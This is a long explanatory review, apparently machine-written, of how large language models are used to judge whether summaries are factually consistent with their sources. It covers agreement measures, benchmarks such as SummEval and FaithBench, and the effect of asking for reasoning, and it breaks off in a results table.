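# Large Language Models as Judges of Summary Factuality, and How Explanations Change Their Agreement with Human Raters

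## What is a factuality judge, and how is its agreement with people measured?

A factuality judge is a large language model that reads a document and a summary of it and decides whether the document supports everything in the summary. The model needs no special training for this task, only a prompt containing the two texts and instructions in ordinary language. Automatic summarisers write fluent sentences that sometimes misreport their source, and human checking is slow and expensive, so developers leave much of the checking to a judge and use its verdicts to compare summarisers.

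The judge also makes mistakes. To measure how often, researchers run it on summaries that human annotators have already assessed and compare its verdicts with the annotators' verdicts, called human labels. The result depends a good deal on what the annotators and the model had to decide, and on how the agreement measure handles a test set in which nearly every summary is factually accurate.

### Consistent with the source, or true?

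The property under test is factual consistency, which some authors call faithfulness. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, gave a definition that later judging prompts copy almost word for word: a consistent summary "contains only statements that are entailed by the source document". A document entails a statement when anyone who accepts the document has to accept the statement as well. Take this invented news item:

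> The Eiffel Tower closed to visitors on Monday after ticket staff walked out over pay. It will reopen on Wednesday. Visitors who had booked for Monday or Tuesday will get a refund.

Here are three summaries of it.

- A pay dispute has shut the Eiffel Tower, which will reopen on Wednesday.
- The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday and will reopen on Tuesday.
- A walkout over pay has closed the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889.

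The article supports the summary about the pay dispute and contradicts the one with the Tuesday reopening. The summary with the date is inconsistent because the article gives no opening date, even though the tower did open in 1889. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, call such a summary "accurate but inconsistent". If the article had misprinted the date as 1899, a summary that repeated 1899 would be consistent but false. A consistency check compares a claim with a single document, which may be wrong, whereas fact checking compares it with all available knowledge.

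In most yes-or-no tests, one unsupported statement makes the whole summary inconsistent, but an omission does not. The summary about the pay dispute, for example, is consistent even though it omits the refunds. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) also allow paraphrase, broader wording and reasonable conclusions from the text. A judge can wrongly penalize omissions. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) describes a one-sentence summary of a football story that three experts each rated 5 out of 5 for consistency. ChatGPT gave it 1 out of 10, mainly because it left out background.

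*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separated content that garbles the document (the Tuesday reopening) from content that comes from outside it (the 1889 date). Annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries from every system contained unsupported material. Most of it came from outside the article, and over 90% of those outside additions were false. Counting true additions as errors therefore made little difference to the scores of the 2020 summarisers. The best system had 26.9% of its summaries rated faithful, and accepting true additions would have raised that by 7.8 points. The rule affected journalists more. By the same standard, 77% of the BBC's own summaries failed, because a reporter's opening sentence often includes background that the rest of the story does not repeat.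 Maynez and colleagues thought true additions acceptable if they make a better summary.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that human writers more often add outside facts on purpose, for context, while language models more often make things up, so checking summaries only against the source is more unfair to human writers. Some newer test sets give true additions a separate label. *FaithBench* (2024), which covers summaries by ten language models, has the label "benign", which *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains as information that world knowledge supports but the article lacks. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) likewise has a separate class for sentences that depend on outside knowledge. Most older benchmarks have no such class. When Laban and colleagues merged six datasets into one benchmark, they labelled all the unsupported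 content in the BBC set "inconsistent", reasoning that the additions were mostly wrong anyway. That reasoning was based on the summarisers of 2020 and may be weaker for newer ones.

### Before prompted judges

For years the standard score for a summary was ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences the summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Suppose the reference for the invented article is "The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday and will reopen on Wednesday." The false summary with the Tuesday reopening scores 0.91 on single words because it matches ten of the eleven. The correct summary about the pay dispute scores only 0.58 because it puts the same news in different words. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) attributes this failure to weighting all words equally, so that a word that reverses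 the meaning counts no more than any other.

Researchers then tried models that deal with meaning. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, but it is trained mostly on pairs of single sentences and works poorly on whole articles. In an example from Laban and colleagues, such a model gave a 0.91 probability of entailment to a summary whose last sentence had no support. When they split both texts into sentences and looked for the best support for each summary sentence, the unsupported one scored 0.04. Kryściński and colleagues trained a checker on sentences that they had corrupted automatically, by swapping names and numbers or inserting a "not". The metric of Wang and colleagues generates questions from the summary, answers them once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the answers. On news summaries that stay close to the article's wording, its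 correlation with human labels was 0.55, against 0.18 for the ROUGE variant that counts word pairs. On freer one-sentence BBC summaries, its correlation was only 0.17. Maynez and colleagues, also using BBC summaries, got 0.04 from their own question-answering metric and 0.43 from an entailment model. None of these methods was dependable across kinds of summary, and each needed its own trained components, whereas a prompted judge needs only a prompt.

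### Three forms of the task

Luo and colleagues gave ChatGPT the task in three forms, all still in use. In the yes-or-no form, the judge gets an article and a summary and answers whether the summary is consistent with the article. ChatGPT sometimes replied instead that a summary was "partially consistent" or "mostly consistent", and they counted both as no, in keeping with the strict rule. In the rating form, the judge gives a number, from 1 to 10 in their prompt and from 1 to 5 in many others. In the choice form, it gets two summaries of the same text, only one of them consistent, and has to pick that one.

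The same prompt can produce a 4 on one run of a language model and a 5 on the next, and there is more than one way to get a single rating from it. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, ran each prompt 20 times and averaged the ratings. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, ran Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 once and read the probabilities each model assigned to the digits 1 to 5 as its first piece of output. If a model puts 0.2 on the digit 3, 0.3 on 4 and 0.5 on 5, the weighted average is 4.3 and the recorded rating is 4, although 5 was the most likely single answer.

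A judge that can pick the correct summary from a pair can still miss the same error when it sees one summary alone. One article that Luo and colleagues used reported that people on welfare payments provided half of a rental company's income. A summary dropped the words "half of", implying that they provided all of it. ChatGPT missed the error when it saw only this summary, but when it also saw a correct version, it picked the correct one and identified the missing proportion. Having both summaries in effect showed ChatGPT where to look, and a judge that checks summaries one at a time doesn't get that help.

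Human labels also change with the form. Most of the 2023 experiments, and many since, use SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 articles. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5. Suppose they rate a summary's consistency 5, 5 and 4. Laban and colleagues, who needed a yes-or-no label, accept only a unanimous 5, so they label the summary inconsistent. Haldar and colleagues use the median, which is 5. Luo and colleagues, in their rating experiment, use the mean, which is 4.67. Results on SummEval can therefore be based on different human labels.

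### One prompt with three endings

A judging prompt contains the instructions, the definition of the property, the two texts and a request for output. Here is a plain one for the yes-or-no form:

> Below are an article and a summary of it. The summary is consistent if the article supports every statement in it. If the article fails to support even one statement, the summary is inconsistent. Go by the article alone, not by what you know from elsewhere.
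>
> Article: {article}
>
> Summary: {summary}

Everything up to this point can stay the same while the ending varies.

- Score-only: "Is the summary consistent? Answer yes or no and write nothing else."
- Reasoning-first: "Compare each statement in the summary with the article and write down what you find. Then, on the last line, answer yes or no: is the summary consistent?"
- Verdict-first: "Is the summary consistent? Answer yes or no on the first line. Then explain your answer."

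For a rating, the judge gives a number instead of a yes or no. Chiang and Lee compared these endings for ratings, calling them "score only", "analyze-rate" (reasoning-first) and "rate-explain" (verdict-first). Some prompts also contain evaluation steps, a checklist that the model has written beforehand from the criteria. The score-only ending is still used. For example, a prompt for judging general chatbot answers in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes the instruction "Do NOT provide any explanation for your evaluation."

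The order matters because a language model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Suppose the judge is reading the summary with the 1889 date. Under the reasoning-first ending, it may write that the summary gives an opening year and the article doesn't, and then use those words in computing its verdict of "no". Under the verdict-first ending, it can write that observation only after the verdict, and if the verdict was "yes", it is then writing a justification for "yes".

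A verdict that comes first cannot depend on the explanation after it. Chiang and Lee note that if someone stopped the output right after the rating, what remained would look exactly like score-only output. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), a study of judges for general chatbot answers, made the same observation about prompts that ask for the conclusion first, and therefore moved the explanation ahead of the score.

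Verdict-first and score-only prompts may yield different verdicts. A verdict-first prompt includes a request for an explanation, which can affect the verdict because it comes before it, even though the explanation itself comes too late to do so.

A model told to reason before answering may still answer first. Luo and colleagues told ChatGPT to explain its reasoning step by step and then answer, but it often opened with the conclusion. In one case it began by calling a summary about an Italian parliamentary vote consistent, then gave as support a fact that, in the researchers' view, did not support that conclusion. Anyone comparing prompt endings therefore has to check what the model wrote as well as what the prompt requested. A reasoning model produces a long chain of thought before its answer even without being asked, so a score-only ending restricts only the final answer.

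### Counting agreement

Suppose human annotators have labelled 1,000 summaries, 900 as consistent and 100 as inconsistent. A judge agrees with them on 855 of the consistent summaries and 60 of the inconsistent ones.

| | Judge: consistent | Judge: inconsistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: consistent | 855 (a) | 45 (b) | 900 |
| Human label: inconsistent | 40 (c) | 60 (d) | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 (N) |

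Raw agreement, or plain accuracy if one takes the human labels as correct, is the share of summaries on which the judge and the label coincide:

raw agreement = (a + d) / N = (855 + 60) / 1,000 = 91.5%

That is less impressive than it looks, because a program that prints "consistent" every time without reading anything agrees with the labels on 90% of the summaries.

Balanced accuracy removes this free credit. It takes the share of consistent summaries that the judge gets right and the share of inconsistent ones that it gets right, and averages the two:

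balanced accuracy = ½ × [a / (a + b) + d / (c + d)] = ½ × (95% + 60%) = 77.5%

The program that always prints "consistent" gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, which makes 50%, the same as coin tossing.

Cohen's kappa goes about it differently. It estimates how much agreement would arise by chance if the judge handed out its verdicts at random, in the proportions in which it actually used them, and then measures how far the real agreement rises above that level:

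kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here 90% of the labels and 89.5% of the judge's verdicts are "consistent". By chance, the two would agree on "consistent" in 0.900 × 0.895 of cases and on "inconsistent" in 0.100 × 0.105, for a total chance agreement of 0.816. Kappa is then (0.915 − 0.816) / (1 − 0.816), or about 0.54, which means the judge's agreement is a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The program that always prints "consistent" has a kappa of 0 because its actual agreement and its chance agreement are both 0.90.

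Real test sets can be this lopsided. In the benchmark of Laban and colleagues, 90.6% of the SummEval summaries are labelled "consistent". The benchmark uses balanced accuracy because this share varies widely, from 85.0% down to 6.6% in the other five datasets. Real judges can also behave like the invented one. Luo and colleagues found that the March 2023 version of ChatGPT recognised more than 95% of the consistent summaries in five of the six datasets but did far worse on the inconsistent ones.

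XSumFaith, the BBC dataset in that benchmark, has the opposite imbalance, with only 10.2% of its summaries consistent. If the invented judge's rates stayed at 95% and 60%, it would perform as follows on a dataset of each kind.

| | Raw agreement | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% consistent: the judge | 91.5% | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| 90% consistent: always "consistent" | 90% | 50% | 0 |
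| 10% consistent: the judge | 63.5% | 77.5% | 0.21 |
| 10% consistent: always "consistent" | 10% | 50% | 0 |

The judge is equally good at recognising each kind of summary in both sets, yet raw agreement falls by 28 points and kappa by more than half. Neither figure means much without the share of consistent summaries. *Thomson* (2026), a recent report on training frontier models, has this problem because it uses two datasets from this benchmark as yes-or-no tests and scores both by plain accuracy. This is harmless for CoGenSumm, where the two labels are almost evenly split, but on XSumFaith a model could reach about 90% by always answering "no".

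One remedy is to balance the sample. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, the judge had marked about 79% of the individual facts as supported, so an annotator who always answered "supported" would have agreed with it about 79% of the time. For the human check, the researchers drew equal numbers of supported and unsupported facts, which reduced that annotator's expected agreement to 50%. The choice form of the task is already balanced because every pair contains one right answer.

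When evening out the numbers of good and bad summaries would waste expensive labels, an alternative is balanced accuracy, which Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Balanced Accuracy* for language-model judges in general. Their reason is that people mostly use a judge to compare systems, and an imperfect judge shrinks the differences between them. The judge in the example flags 60% of bad summaries and 5% of good ones, so a summariser with 10% bad summaries will appear to have 10.5%, and one with 20% will appear to have 16%. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5.5. The shrinking factor, 0.55, is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which always equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A judge with higher balanced accuracy therefore preserves more of the real difference.

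The advice is less compelling for other uses. Collot and colleagues give the example of two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 chatbot responses, 83 of which contain one. The judge they prefer finds 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while the other finds 47 and raises 69. Their preferred judge has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%) but lower plain accuracy (85% against 90%). Someone who has to review every flagged response by hand might reasonably choose the other judge. Similarly, 45 of the 105 summaries that the invented judge rejects are fine, which can't be seen from its balanced accuracy of 77.5%. The two rates that balanced accuracy averages, together with the make-up of the test set, are more informative than any single figure.

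### When the verdicts are numbers

Ratings need other measures, because when the experts give a summary a 5, a judge that gives it a 4 is closer than one that gives it a 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's ratings and the human ratings follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Kendall correlation uses only the order of the ratings. It is the number of pairs of summaries that the judge and the experts rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties.

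Both measures ignore the level of the ratings. A judge that scored every summary exactly one point below the experts would have a perfect correlation and a raw agreement of zero. Correlation is therefore enough for ranking summarisers, but not for applying a rule such as "reject anything under 4". Haldar and colleagues avoid this problem by using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works on ordered scales and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For consistency on SummEval, they report an alpha of 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 3.5.

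Agreement also depends on which summaries are compared with one another. Chiang and Lee compute Pearson correlation once, over all 1,600 SummEval summaries. They compute Kendall correlation separately for the 16 summaries of each article and average over the 100 articles, which tests whether the judge ranks summaries of the same article as people do. More than 90% of the summaries have full marks for consistency, so an average article has only one or two that fall short, and its coefficient depends largely on how the judge ranks those. If all 16 summaries of an article have full marks, the coefficient is undefined.

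Interpreting a judge's agreement with people also requires knowing how much the people agree with each other, since annotators differ and some labels are wrong. In *DocScope* (2026), which used answers about long documents rather than summaries, annotators agreed with the majority on 92% of items, while their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. In the meeting-summary study, two annotators labelled the same 741 facts, and *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* treats the kappa between them as the ceiling for the judge. The judge reached that ceiling when assessing whether summaries were complete, but fell short when assessing whether the source supported them.

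## How closely do GPT-4 and later models agree with human raters?

Agreement varies more between benchmarks than between strong models. In 2023, GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 89% on news summaries that stay close to the article's wording and 67% on freely worded ones. Guessing would give 50% on either kind. Later models have raised some of these scores, but most results on ordinary summaries still lie between 75% and 88%. On a benchmark of disputed cases, GPT-4o did only a little better than guessing.

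### GPT-4 on the older benchmarks

Two studies tested GPT-4 in the months after its release. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Summaries with Large Language Models* (Chen, Gao and He, 2023) used three sets of news summaries. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) used one set of news summaries and one of chat summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy for GPT-4 and for the best of the trained checkers that came before prompted judges.

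| Benchmark | Who wrote the summaries | Who labelled them | GPT-4 | Best trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 systems, old and new, for CNN and Daily Mail articles | Three experts | 88.8% | 76.6% |
| XSumFaith | Summarisers of 2020, one sentence per BBC article | Annotators for Maynez and colleagues | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| XSumSota | BART and T5, two stronger pretrained models, one sentence per BBC article | Two earlier research teams | 75.2% | 72.8% |
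| AggreFact | Pretrained models of the same generation, for news articles | Crowd workers and experts, in several merged datasets | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| DialSummEval | Systems older than today's chatbots, for short chats | Three trained students | 68.4% | 64.4% |

GPT-4 beat the trained checkers by 12 points on SummEval and by 1 to 4 points on three other datasets, but it scored lower than one of them on AggreFact. It also wasn't always far ahead of other language models. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, scored 88.0% on SummEval, and Flan-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters, scored 75.1% on XSumSota. Other models could hardly do the task, such as Claude 1.3, which scored 50.6% on AggreFact.

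Rewording is the most likely reason for the gap between SummEval and the two XSum sets. CNN and Daily Mail summaries reuse much of the article's text, so a judge can often find the matching sentence and compare the two. An XSum summary compresses a whole article into one new sentence, and the judge has to work out whether the article supports it. Differences in GPT-4's prompts may also have contributed to the gap. On SummEval it judged one sentence at a time after seeing two worked examples, while on the XSum sets it answered a plain question with no examples.

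Results for other models suggest that the prompt is not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 the same plain question on all three datasets, and it scored 81.5% on SummEval but 60.3% and 74.1% on the two XSum sets. Flan-T5's scores fell similarly, from 85.2% to 58.6% and 75.1%. ChatGPT was an exception, scoring between 63% and 68% on all three.

GPT-4 did 8 points better on the XSum summaries by BART and T5 than on those by weaker systems. One might expect the opposite, since better systems make subtler mistakes, and earlier research had found that trained checkers do worse on their summaries. Chen and colleagues kept the two XSum sets apart for that reason. Different people labelled the two sets, so the result is weak evidence against the expectation, but it does mean that one can't predict a judge's score from the strength of the summariser alone.

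DialSummEval shows in more detail where GPT-4 and the annotators disagree. Each summary has an average rating from 1 to 5, and Laban and colleagues grouped the summaries into bands by that average. GPT-4 labeled 2% of the summaries in the lowest band consistent and 88% of those in the highest. For averages between about 2.5 and 4, it labeled between a quarter and just over half consistent. The annotators had not given a clear verdict on these summaries either, but yes-or-no scoring requires each summary to count as consistent or inconsistent. Laban and colleagues concluded that ratings were a poor basis for testing judges and built a benchmark without a middle band.

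### SummEdits and the effect of small errors

That benchmark, SummEdits, starts with summaries known to be good and edits them. An annotator reads a document and its "seed" summary, and rejects the pair if the summary has any factual error or other flaw. About 58% of the pairs passed this check. ChatGPT then writes many small edits of the seed. Some change only the wording, while others change the meaning, as when a method for "limited" training data becomes one for "abundant" data. The same annotator labels each edited version consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and the benchmark leaves out the borderline ones, about 6% of the total.

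Using one annotator per document saves a lot of work, because someone who has already read the document and checked the seed only has to decide whether a small edit matters. Laban and colleagues put the cost at about $300 for each kind of text, against an estimated $6,000 for standard labelling. To check whether the labels depended on the annotator, they had several people label at least a fifth of the summaries. Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.82 with the borderline category included and 0.92 without it.

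The finished benchmark has 6,348 summaries of ten kinds of text, from news to Shakespeare scenes. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, compared with 90.9% for human annotators, 71.3% for ChatGPT and 65.7% for the best trained checker. The benchmark excludes borderline cases, so the 8.5-point gap between GPT-4 and humans comes from errors that people find fairly clear-cut.

Much of that shortfall seems to come from GPT-4 failing to find the altered detail. In a separate test, Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4 the seed summary along with the edited one, so it could see what had changed. Its score rose to 88.9%, close to the human level. The effect was largest for summaries of US bills, where GPT-4 otherwise did worst. It scored 71.1% on these without the seed summary and 85.5% with it, compared with 87.5% for people.

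GPT-4's score also depended on the kind of error and on how many kinds a summary contained. It scored 92.7% when an edit had inserted a negation, but only about 82% when the edit had altered a name or phrase or swapped a word for its opposite. It scored 81.0% when a summary contained one type of damaging edit and 94.3% when it contained all four. The quality of the summariser probably matters too, because a judge can reach the right verdict on a bad summariser's work by catching any one of several mistakes, while a good summariser may leave only a single wrong name to catch.

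### Summaries of conversations

*TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on errors that language models had made. It used 100 transcripts of 800 to 1,200 words, half from broadcast interviews and half from city council meetings, with three topics chosen for each. GPT-3.5 and four smaller open models wrote a summary on each topic. Professional linguists labelled every sentence, and a summary counted as inconsistent if any sentence was unsupported.

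The table shows balanced accuracy for whole summaries, separately for topics central to the conversation and for side topics. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether one text supports another.

| Judge | Interviews, main topic | Interviews, side topic | Council, main topic | Council, side topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.7% | 78.9% | 74.7% | 83.1% |
| AlignScore | 65.5% | 72.1% | 63.4% | 71.8% |
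| GPT-3.5 | 59.6% | 65.8% | 63.2% | 65.7% |

GPT-4 had the highest balanced accuracy on three of the four sets, and AlignScore had the highest on the fourth. AlignScore also beat GPT-3.5 on all four, though by only 0.2 points on the main topics of council meetings. The other trained checkers beat GPT-3.5 in most cases, and the open language models that Tang and colleagues tested as judges scored below 60%. The trained checkers caught a larger share of errors of every type than GPT-4 did, but GPT-4 had higher balanced accuracy because it raised fewer false alarms.

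Both kinds of judge did better on side topics, probably because of the kind of mistakes summarisers make there. When a conversation barely mentions a topic, summarisers tend to add outside information, and unfamiliar names or events are relatively easy to spot. Errors about the main topic are often smaller. For example, one summary in the dataset described a trial as "set to begin" on Monday when it was due to resume, and another presented an interviewee's opinion about airlines as fact.

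The type of text alone does not explain GPT-4's low score on DialSummEval, even though that benchmark and TofuEval both seem to show that dialogue is hard for a judge. On SummEdits, GPT-4 scored 82.9% on summaries of messenger-style chats and 83.3% on news. Those chats come from the same collection as the ones in DialSummEval, where GPT-4 scored only 68.4%. The two benchmarks differ in how the errors got into the summaries and in how clear the human labels are, and either difference could account for the 14-point gap. Dialogue may still matter indirectly, because summarisers make subtle mistakes more often when they have to keep track of who said what.

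### FaithBench, a benchmark of disputed cases

The lowest scores come from *FaithBench*, largely because of how it selected articles. It drew them from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. For each article, *FaithBench* kept ten summaries, from ten models in eight families, and ran five detectors on them, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as prompted judges. An article qualified if the detectors disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries.

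Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting such errors, then labelled 660 summaries of 66 articles. They also found the task hard. When they worked alone in the first round, their agreement in some batches was no better than chance. After discussion, Krippendorff's alpha for the clear cases reached 0.75.

Every detector scored near 50% on FaithBench. GPT-4-Turbo was the best at 57.7%, GPT-4o got 56.3%, and GPT-3.5 got 44.9%, which is worse than guessing. The scores are low partly because the benchmark selected summaries on which detectors disagreed. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%. GPT-4o's low score is therefore weak evidence of how often it goes wrong on a random summary, but it does show that GPT-4o is a poor way to settle disagreements between detectors.

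FaithBench also makes document length look less important. Judges did worse on its articles than on the transcripts in TofuEval, even though the articles are far shorter (half have between about 106 and 380 words).

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested GPT-4o on four datasets in 2025. With the prompt that worked best for it overall, its balanced accuracy was 80.4% on AggreFact, 85.1% on news summaries by GPT-4, Llama 2 and other language models, 81.6% on the council-meeting part of TofuEval and 62.5% on FaithBench. The average is 77.4%, or about 82% without FaithBench. The FaithBench figure is higher than the original 56.3% partly because this test left out summaries with the grey-area labels "benign" and "questionable". GPT-4o's AggreFact score is 7 points above GPT-4's in 2023, though the prompts were different.

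*HalluGuard* (2025) reports similar averages on a wider collection of eleven datasets, some of which contain no summaries. GPT-4o averages 75.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.2%. This gap is much smaller than the variation between datasets, on which GPT-4o's scores range from 59.6% to 86.5%.

### What FaithJudge adds, and when it can help

The 2025 leaderboard study also found a way to do much better on FaithBench. Its method, FaithJudge, shows the judge other summaries of the same article together with what human annotators wrote about them: which phrases were unsupported, which passages in the article they related to and how serious the problem was. When GPT-4o judged one of an article's ten summaries, it had the annotations for the other nine in its prompt. Its balanced accuracy rose to 79.5%, from 65.9% at best with ordinary prompts. (A reasoning model, o3-mini, did better still.)

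Most of the gain comes from the annotations. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, scored 57.9% at best without the annotations and 71.9% with them, which was higher than GPT-4o's score without them. The annotations help because different summarisers tend to make mistakes on the same passages of an article. If an article describes two people with the same profession and three summaries have mixed them up, the annotations show the judge which passage to check. With more annotated summaries in the prompt, FaithJudge caught more of the errors and raised only slightly more false alarms.

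If nobody has annotated an article, the prompt can't include such notes. Annotations of another article would still show the judge what counts as an error, but not where this article is easy to misread. The experiment always supplied notes on the same article, so the 79.5% is not an estimate for articles without them. FaithJudge suits a leaderboard, where people annotate a fixed set of articles once and use the notes to check each new model's summaries of them. A company that wants to check summaries of today's emails would first have to pay people to annotate summaries of those emails.

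### Judges of 2026 on news summaries

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with their built-in reasoning off or at its lowest setting. On SummEval, GPT-5 Mini agreed with the labels in 88.7% of cases and Gemini in 86.9%. GPT-5 Mini's figure is close to GPT-4's 88.8% from 2023, but the two aren't directly comparable because GPT-5 Mini's is plain accuracy. In the version of SummEval the paper used, 81.6% of the summaries are labelled "consistent", so always giving that answer would score only 7 points lower than GPT-5 Mini.

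They did not report balanced accuracy, but it can be roughly estimated from the first 100 disputed summaries, for which they listed how often each model flagged a summary labelled consistent and how often it passed one labelled inconsistent. If the remaining disputes followed the same pattern, both models have a balanced accuracy of about 81%. That would be below GPT-4's score, but the labels and prompts differ too much to conclude that judges have got worse.

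Their other dataset, QAGS-C, is more informative because its two labels are almost evenly split. It has 235 news summaries, and three annotators checked each sentence. GPT-5 Mini missed 22 of the 122 inconsistent summaries and wrongly flagged 11 of the 113 consistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86%. Gemini missed 13 and wrongly flagged 16, for 88%. On both datasets, the two models agreed with each other more often than either did with the labels, which suggests that some of the labels may be wrong.

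Recent open models do less well when agreement is measured on ratings. Haldar and colleagues found that, on SummEval's original 1-to-5 scale for consistency, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 both agreed with human raters less than experts agree with each other.

Outside English news, the choice of judge can matter a lot, even among recent models. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check 1,000 summaries that a small model had written in a language with little training data. GPT-5.2 found unsupported content in none of the summaries, while Claude found it in 25.5%. Five annotators then reviewed 100 cases in which the judges differed and agreed with Claude in 84% of them.

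### Long summaries and long documents

A longer summary gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences, and its mistakes are independent. Under the strict rule, it will reject about 14% of flawless three-sentence summaries (1 − 0.95³) and about 34% of flawless eight-sentence summaries (1 − 0.95⁸).

Real data show this effect less plainly. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-32B judge summaries sentence by sentence. A human annotator who could not see the model's verdicts disagreed with them on only 10 to 14% of sentences. The researchers then applied the strict rule and compared the result with the benchmarks' labels for whole summaries. The correlation was 0.40 on DiverSumm, whose summaries average 8.5 sentences, and 0.39 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which average 3.3. It was only 0.19 on a third set, which has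 about two sentences per summary.

The judge was fairly accurate on single sentences, but its agreement with people about whole summaries was low at every length. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to the human labels, arguing that annotators often pass a summary when most of it is right. If they do, a strict judge will disagree with them more as summaries get longer, even when it makes no mistakes.

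*DocScope* covers long documents, but its judges checked individual facts in answers to questions, not summaries. Their agreement with the human labels was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus. Judges can evidently handle long sources when they check one fact at a time. They may not do as well with a full summary of a long document, because they first have to notice which of its many statements need checking.

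### Medical and legal summaries

In medicine, an LLM judge may match the experts without either being very reliable. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 judge plain-language summaries of radiology findings. They first altered the reports, for example by changing "mild" to "severe", to test whether summarisers keep fine detail. Two radiologists in training rated 105 summaries written by GPT-5-mini, using the same criteria as the judge. A summary counted as faithful only if it preserved each finding's condition, location, severity and degree of certainty.

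Paschali and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the first rater's uses that the second rater matched with the share of the second's uses that the first matched. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over the labels. GPT-5 scored 0.55 and 0.56 overall against the two radiologists, who scored 0.53 against each other. Its agreement with the radiologists was therefore comparable to their agreement with each other, as Paschali and colleagues say.

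Two raters who assigned yes-or-no labels at random, in the same proportions, would score about 0.50. On faithfulness, GPT-5 scored 0.52 with one radiologist and 0.59 with the other, and the radiologists scored 0.54 with each other. On whether a summary contained invented material, GPT-5 scored 0.52 with both radiologists, who scored 0.46 with each other. With margins of about 0.05, most of these figures are hard to tell apart from chance. Agreement on whether the summary reflected the altered terms was clearly better, at around 0.60. That question had three possible answers, which puts chance nearer 0.33, and the radiologists had a list of the alterations.

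The raters disagreed partly because it is hard to decide what counts as an error in a text written for patients. At least two of the three raters (two radiologists and GPT-5) flagged 66 of the 105 summaries as containing invented material. The researchers reviewed those 66 by hand and found 100 unsupported additions, 45 of which were recommendations for follow-up. A strict reader will reject such a recommendation, while another may see it as a normal part of talking to a patient. The study can't establish that GPT-5 is a good judge of these summaries, because the radiologists did not agree with each other well enough to provide a standard.

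For legal texts, the strongest-looking result is for general quality rather than factuality. *CourtPressGER* (2025) compared a judge's scores with human rankings of ten systems that turn German court rulings into press releases, and found an absolute rank correlation of 0.94. But averaging over many press releases cancels out much of the judge's error on each one, and a system can rank high for good writing. GPT-4's 71.1% on the edited summaries of US bills is an older result, but it is more useful to a lawyer because it measures whether the judge notices that one detail in a summary no longer matches the text.

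## Does asking for reasoning improve yes-or-no verdicts?

Telling a judge to reason before it gives a yes-or-no verdict has no consistent effect. In 2023, one team found that it raised ChatGPT's balanced accuracy on SummEval by 7 points, while another found a 5-point drop. GPT-4 did worse with reasoning in a small experiment that the researchers left out of the published version of their paper. Making the judge check a summary sentence by sentence has helped more often, probably because it makes a lenient judge stricter.

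### Two experiments with ChatGPT

Luo and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in the last line. The score-only prompt ended with "Answer (yes or no)", the other with "Explain your reasoning step by step then answer (yes or no) the question". This is ChatGPT's balanced accuracy with each prompt on their six datasets:

| Dataset | Score-only | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
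| CoGenSumm | 63.3% | 74.3% | +11.0 |
| SummEval | 76.5% | 83.3% | +6.8 |
| FactCC | 74.7% | 79.5% | +4.8 |
| Polytope | 56.9% | 61.4% | +4.5 |
| FRANK | 80.9% | 82.6% | +1.7 |
| XSumFaith | 64.7% | 63.1% | −1.6 |

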